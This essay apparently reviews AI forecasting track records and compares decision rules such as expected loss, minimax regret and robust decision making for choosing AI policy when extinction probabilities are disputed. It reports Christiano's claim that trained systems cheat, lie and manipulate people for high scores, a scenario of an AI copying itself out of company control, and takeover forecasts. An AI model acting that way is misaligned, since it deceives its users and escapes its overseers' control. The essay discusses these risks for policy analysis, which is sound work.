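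Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect progress in technologies they know well, in which case their better results on AI were partly luck.

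Simple rules, such as predicting no change or continuing the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would also mean predicting human survival every year, which would be wrong only in the year humans went extinct, if that ever happened.

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. So although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the better forecasters in the tournament weren't noticeably more worried about extinction than the worse ones.

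### Is progress behind schedule or ahead of it?

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, overestimated progress on one and underestimated it on the other two. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Those who expected machines to overtake people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

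More recent results agree with the tournament's. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from benchmark results that the median expert on its regular panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, with AI experts somewhat closer. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Some bold forecasts failed. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

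*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast to check. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so events could unfold more slowly than in the scenario without proving them wrong.

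AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual change in each measure with the change predicted in the AI 2027 story. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding test was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. The group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to mid-2028.

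In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with 75% as their main figure. AI probably did speed up, but they had also removed older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. The method of averaging also affects the result. Counting every prediction equally in the first grading would have given a pace of 75% instead of 65%, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power and most of those were on schedule. The forecasters were also grading their own work, although they published their figures for others to check.

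By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration.

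The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that in real research, which is messier than a benchmark, the tasks AI can reliably finish are far shorter than *AI 2027* predicted, and that the gap grew between June and October. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published as much detail. Both findings could be correct, since AI that handles many short tasks well can speed up a company a lot. But the speed-up at Anthropic matters more for the forecast of a takeoff. It also looks like a mild version of what Yudkowsky described in 2008, although doubling a company's rate of progress is very different from overtaking the world in a few weeks.

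### Capability and catastrophe

These records mostly cover what AI can do, and people who forecast that well don't always forecast the consequences well. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a description of the next five years that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate, though the post's author had since worked with him on *AI 2027*. But Kokotajlo wrongly predicted a rise in AI propaganda. The 421 people in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

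Some errors were on the side of optimism. The same people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, and it did.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky once feared, but that technology never arrived, so there was no test of whether it would have killed everyone.

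A forecaster who was wrong about AI capabilities should reconsider the risk, but the correction may be small. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by estimating a 20% chance that AI powerful enough to cause extinction would arrive by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction if it did. Even if they became certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would rise only to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. To go much higher, they would also have to decide that such AI was more likely to cause extinction than they had thought.

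The same is true for a reader who is deciding whom to believe. Suppose they divide their trust among four views, and then see evidence that is four times as probable if progress is fast as if it is slow:

| View | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, catastrophe likely | 20% | 36% |
| Fast progress, catastrophe unlikely | 20% | 36% |
| Slow progress, catastrophe likely | 10% | 5% |
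| Slow progress, catastrophe unlikely | 50% | 23% |

Their confidence that progress will be fast rises from 40% to 73%, but their confidence in the two views in which AI leads to catastrophe rises only from 30% to 41%. The second increase occurs only because, in this example, worried people were more common among those who expected fast progress. The evidence doesn't help distinguish between the first two views.

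The records of Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano show little connection between how well a person's past AI forecasts turned out and how likely that person thinks doom is. Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky in their debate, and Yudkowsky's forecast about the Olympiad was better than Christiano's. In 2023, Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Ranking the three by their past results would therefore put the lowest estimate first and the highest second. The estimates also measure different things, since Hanson would accept some futures in which AI replaces humanity that Yudkowsky would call doom.

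Christiano's estimate relies instead on evidence about how AI systems behave. He argues that current training produces systems that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that nobody has a dependable fix. Forecasts of how often the next systems will do this, and of whether new training methods will stop it, would test his view better than more forecasts of their exam results.

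The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Some are about harm, including deaths in public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, so the results will give a better idea of who can forecast disasters. The results will also show whether the superforecasters were right to give only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, compared with 9% from the experts.

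## Choosing what to do when the probabilities are disputed

Companies and governments must make decisions about AI long before 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what to do, depending on the downsides of each option.

### When a disagreement about probability doesn't matter

Suppose a government can let AI companies proceed or make them slow down, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is either true or false. The losses in this table are invented, on a scale where the death of everyone counts as 100:

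| Action | Loss if the argument is true | Loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 40 | 5 |

Slowing down might not prevent the catastrophe, so the expected loss is still 40 if the argument is true. If the argument is false, slowing down delays new medicines and other benefits, which is a loss of 5. For someone whose credence in the argument is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* from proceeding and 40*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from slowing down. Slowing down is better if *p* is above about 7.7%. Someone at 15% and someone at 95% should therefore both want to slow down, and they don't have to settle their disagreement first.

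If slowing down costs 70 when the argument is false, perhaps because it would take a harsh worldwide system of enforcement, the threshold rises to 54% and the same two people disagree about what to do:

| Credence in the argument | Expected loss from proceeding | From slowing down, if needless slowing costs 5 | From slowing down, if needless slowing costs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.75 | 68.5 |
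| 15% | 15 | 10.25 | 65.5 |
| 95% | 95 | 38.25 | 41.5 |

Both thresholds come from one division:

threshold odds = loss from slowing down needlessly ÷ loss that slowing down prevents

This is 5 ÷ 60 (odds of 1 to 12) in the first case and 70 ÷ 60 (odds of 7 to 6) in the second.

People may also disagree about how much slowing down would help. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and someone who shares its view might think a modest slowdown would reduce the loss only from 100 to 95. Even if the loss from needless slowing is just 5, the threshold is then 50%.

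The decision also depends on how much people value the future. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance. Suppose someone gives the argument the same chance of being right and counts everyone dying as a loss of 100. They should accept a slowdown that prevents 60% of that loss only if the loss from slowing needlessly is below 0.07, less than a thousandth of the loss from everyone dying. If they also count all the people who would never be born, and so put the loss at a million, the same slowdown is worth a needless loss of 5 at any odds better than 1 to 120,000, and the sceptic's odds are far better than that, at about 1 to 830.

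A published P(doom) is often the wrong number to use for *p*. Suppose someone thinks the argument is 10% likely to be true, but expects governments to slow AI down and thinks this would remove 60% of the danger. Their P(doom) is 4%, which is below the 7.7% threshold. A government that used it as *p* would let companies proceed, even though the figure is that low only because the person expected governments to slow AI down.

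### Choosing the smallest regret

Some people would rather decide without *p*. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule for this called minimax regret. The regret of an action in a given future is the loss it causes there minus the smallest loss any available action would have caused. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the first table, proceeding has a regret of 60 if the argument is true, because slowing down would have led to a loss of 40 instead of 100. Slowing down has a regret of 5 if the argument is false. Slowing down is therefore the better choice under the rule, because its largest possible regret is smaller. If needless slowing leads to a loss of 70, its regret is larger than 60 and proceeding is the better choice.

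With only two actions and two possibilities, the rule always gives the same answer as a credence of 50%. Nobody has to supply a probability, but the rule isn't neutral between someone who puts the probability at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 95%.

Adding an option can also change the answer, even if nobody takes that option. Suppose slowing down needlessly causes a loss of 70, and the government could also halt AI, with a loss of 10 if the argument is true and 80 if it is false. The largest regrets are now 90 for proceeding, 70 for slowing down and 80 for halting. The rule switches from proceeding to slowing down, although the losses from those two actions are the same as before.

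In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) list other faults that Savage recognised. The rule can give too much influence to improbable disasters, it gives a view the same importance however few people hold it, and people can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take each possibility. Savage meant it for groups that are vague about the probabilities but can see that some strategies would keep even the largest loss acceptably small. The first table fits that description fairly well, since slowing down never leads to a regret of more than 5, but the second doesn't, because no choice there guarantees a regret below 60.

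### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed a more careful way to use regret while working at RAND, an American research organisation. They call it robust decision making, and it is for situations of deep uncertainty, in which they include disagreement about how to value the outcomes. It works roughly like this:

1. List the possible actions, the important facts nobody controls, the ways these might combine to produce an outcome, and the standards by which different people would judge it.
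2. Have a computer run each action through a very large number of possible futures, anywhere from hundreds to millions.
3. Search for futures in which an action has high regret, and work out what they have in common.
4. Redesign the action to deal with those failures, often by letting it change as new information arrives, and test it again.
5. Prefer an action that does tolerably well in nearly all the futures, then ask how likely its remaining failures would have to be before a different action was better.

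The researchers tried this on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One policy held pollution per unit of economic output constant after 2010. It looked good until a computer search found its worst case, in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past and the policy destroyed their economic growth. They then added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the annual cost went above 1% of output. The new policy did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, people were extremely sensitive to pollution, and epidemics killed many of them.

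Finally, the researchers found the policy that did best in those 51 futures and compared it with the safety valve. The new policy was the better choice only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. This means a credence of about 19% that one of the 51 will happen, compared with 2% if all the futures are equally likely. When the researchers allowed for an unexpected leap in technology, these thresholds fell to about five times as likely and a credence of about 12%.

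So robust decision making still uses probabilities, but leaves them until the end, when people have to answer only one or two questions about them. Someone who can't say how likely every possible future is may still be able to say whether a particular kind of future has more or less than a 19% chance. Lempert and colleagues present their example as a demonstration, because the model was too simple to guide real policy and RAND experts stood in for the people with an interest in the decision. Lempert also hopes that working through many models together can repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, officials and the public (*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, 2025).

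*tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on LessWrong, recommends similar tools and generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the one to three that seem most likely. This would probably help with questions such as how quickly companies will adopt AI, where there are measurements to build a model from. Nobody has measured how a superintelligent system behaves, so a computer model of one could only show what follows from each side's assumptions.

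Deciding which futures to include is also hard. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, and would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one. By that standard, the list should include both a future in which superintelligent AI kills everyone and one in which a slowdown delays a vaccine and a pandemic kills everyone. Every action then fails completely in some future, so the choice depends on the last step, where people have to say how likely those futures are.

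### Should anyone use probabilities at all?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2023 blog post that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He accepted that AI might destroy humanity, but considered this a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine. He thought society should go ahead with developing AI, partly because China would otherwise do so first.

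Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. If an alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would know what the aliens wanted, and few people would find that comforting. Alexander also pointed out that if you know nothing about a claim, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of about 50%, which would be terrifying for extinction.

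Alexander is right that uncertainty isn't a reason to expect safety, but 50% is an arbitrary starting point because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. Weighting them equally gives extinction a probability of 50% if the only alternative is survival, but a third if the alternatives are a golden age and something in between. Cowen's comparison has a similar weakness. Extinction looks improbable when he sets it beside hundreds of other specific futures, but it could happen in many ways. His point about China is stronger because it concerns the downside of slowing down and doesn't depend on how uncertain the future is.

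Narayanan and Kapoor made a more detailed case against these probabilities in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that there are no similar past events to count, no accepted theory to calculate from, and no way to check how good anyone's personal judgement is on this question. They still recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

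That sounds like robust decision making, but it is stricter. In the first table, slowing down loses 5 if the argument is false, so it isn't worthwhile if the risk is negligible, and a government following this advice would reject it. Someone who puts the risk at 15% would consider that a mistake. Under a rule that accepts only policies with no loss in the safe case, the dangerous case can't affect any choice that involves a sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments shouldn't impose sacrifices on people based on a number nobody can justify. This is a reasonable view about when governments may restrict people, and it wouldn't become wrong if the risk turned out to be 15%.

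Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a P(doom) gives no information about the world. If a group of cardiologists looked at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, we would doubt their method. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that even personal probabilities are subject to the problem of choosing which past cases to compare an event with. Cosmos Institute also objects that no outcome could show a 30% estimate to be wrong.

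The last objection applies to any single forecast. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 30% chance and it happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong either. We can check that forecaster's other forecasts, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, which is a good reason to distrust precise figures for it. But a government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose whether to let companies proceed or slow them down. If it accepts the loss figures in the first table and lets them proceed, it is acting as though its credence were below 7.7%.

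Cosmos Institute answers that institutions often act without such a number. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, begin with cheap measures they can reverse, and wait for observable milestones before committing more money. This is good advice when the measures are cheap, because the threshold is so low that almost everyone's estimate exceeds it. It doesn't help much when the threshold is 54%, because either choice means giving up a lot.

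A rough number can still explain a disagreement. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated whether to restrict superintelligence, Tegmark put P(doom) above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. Figures that far apart would lead them to disagree about what to do under a wide range of assumptions about the size of the losses. Someone at 30% and someone at 70% would often agree about what to do, so they would waste time arguing about which figure is better.

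### Waiting for better evidence

People who distrust the current estimates often suggest waiting. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may commit to rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Whether waiting is sensible depends largely on whether a warning would arrive in time. Suppose a government lets companies proceed but slows them down if it sees a warning sign. If the argument is true, slowing down at that point costs 50 instead of 40 because it is late, and missing the warning costs 100. If the argument is false, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which costs 5. If a true danger has a 90% chance of producing a timely warning, the expected losses from waiting are:

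if the argument is true: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55
if it is false: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

If the chance of a timely warning is 90%, slowing down immediately, which carries a loss of 40 if the argument is true and 5 if it is false, is better only for someone whose credence in the argument is above 23%. If the chance of a warning is only 20%, the loss from waiting when the argument is true rises to 90, and the threshold falls to about 8%. A person with a credence of 15% should therefore wait if the chance of a warning is 90% and act immediately if it is 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to seem manageable until shortly before it is too late, so they would put the chance of a useful warning much closer to 20% than to 90%.

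Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence depends on what AI companies choose to publish, because they have most of the information about their systems, and on which harms are easy to measure. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for decades by demanding more proof. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies register their models, report incidents, give outside assessors access and protect employees who reveal problems.

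These rules are a good example of a robust action. They are a small burden compared with a slowdown, and sceptics and believers can each expect the results to support their view. Critics can object that paperwork is harder on small companies than on large ones, or that governments will later use the reports as an excuse for stricter rules. The evidence may also fit both views equally well, as much of the evidence about today's AI systems does. The rules would work better if people also said in advance how they would respond to particular findings.

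Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that a public authority keep a list of scenarios, such as an AI model copying itself out of a company's control without being able to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act.

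People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still agree on such a plan. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance of ever having to carry it out expects it to cost almost nothing, while a believer thinks it will probably be needed. Mengesha recognises that companies may resist, because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain, and that badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms. The plans would also be useless if the first serious failure killed everyone. Mengesha still considers prevention the most valuable way to reduce existential risk, so the plans would have to supplement it.

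### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right".

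Amodei and Musk are much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 99%. All three estimates are above 7.7%, so under the first table all three men would support at least a slowdown. The heads of companies that are already ahead may also have commercial reasons to want one, so their support is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if a slowdown could only hurt them.

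Amodei's decision to act alone on evaluators but not on speed also makes sense when the losses are compared. If one company slows down and its rivals don't, the catastrophe may happen anyway. In the first table, the loss from slowing down alone would then be about 100 if the argument is true and 5 if it is false. That is no better than proceeding if the argument is true, and worse if it is false, so even someone who was 95% sure of the argument would gain nothing by slowing down unless others did too. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed to avoid it, they stopped contributing, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

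Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and President Trump didn't have to give a probability to take a position on slowing down AI. Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry didn't have to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his company's decision to hold back a model. He could think the danger is as large as Amodei does and still believe that companies can deal with it one model at a time. Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI.

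The two sides did agree on something less demanding. At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so the companies gave up very little by signing it. Their signatures don't show that they would slow down if an auditor told them to.
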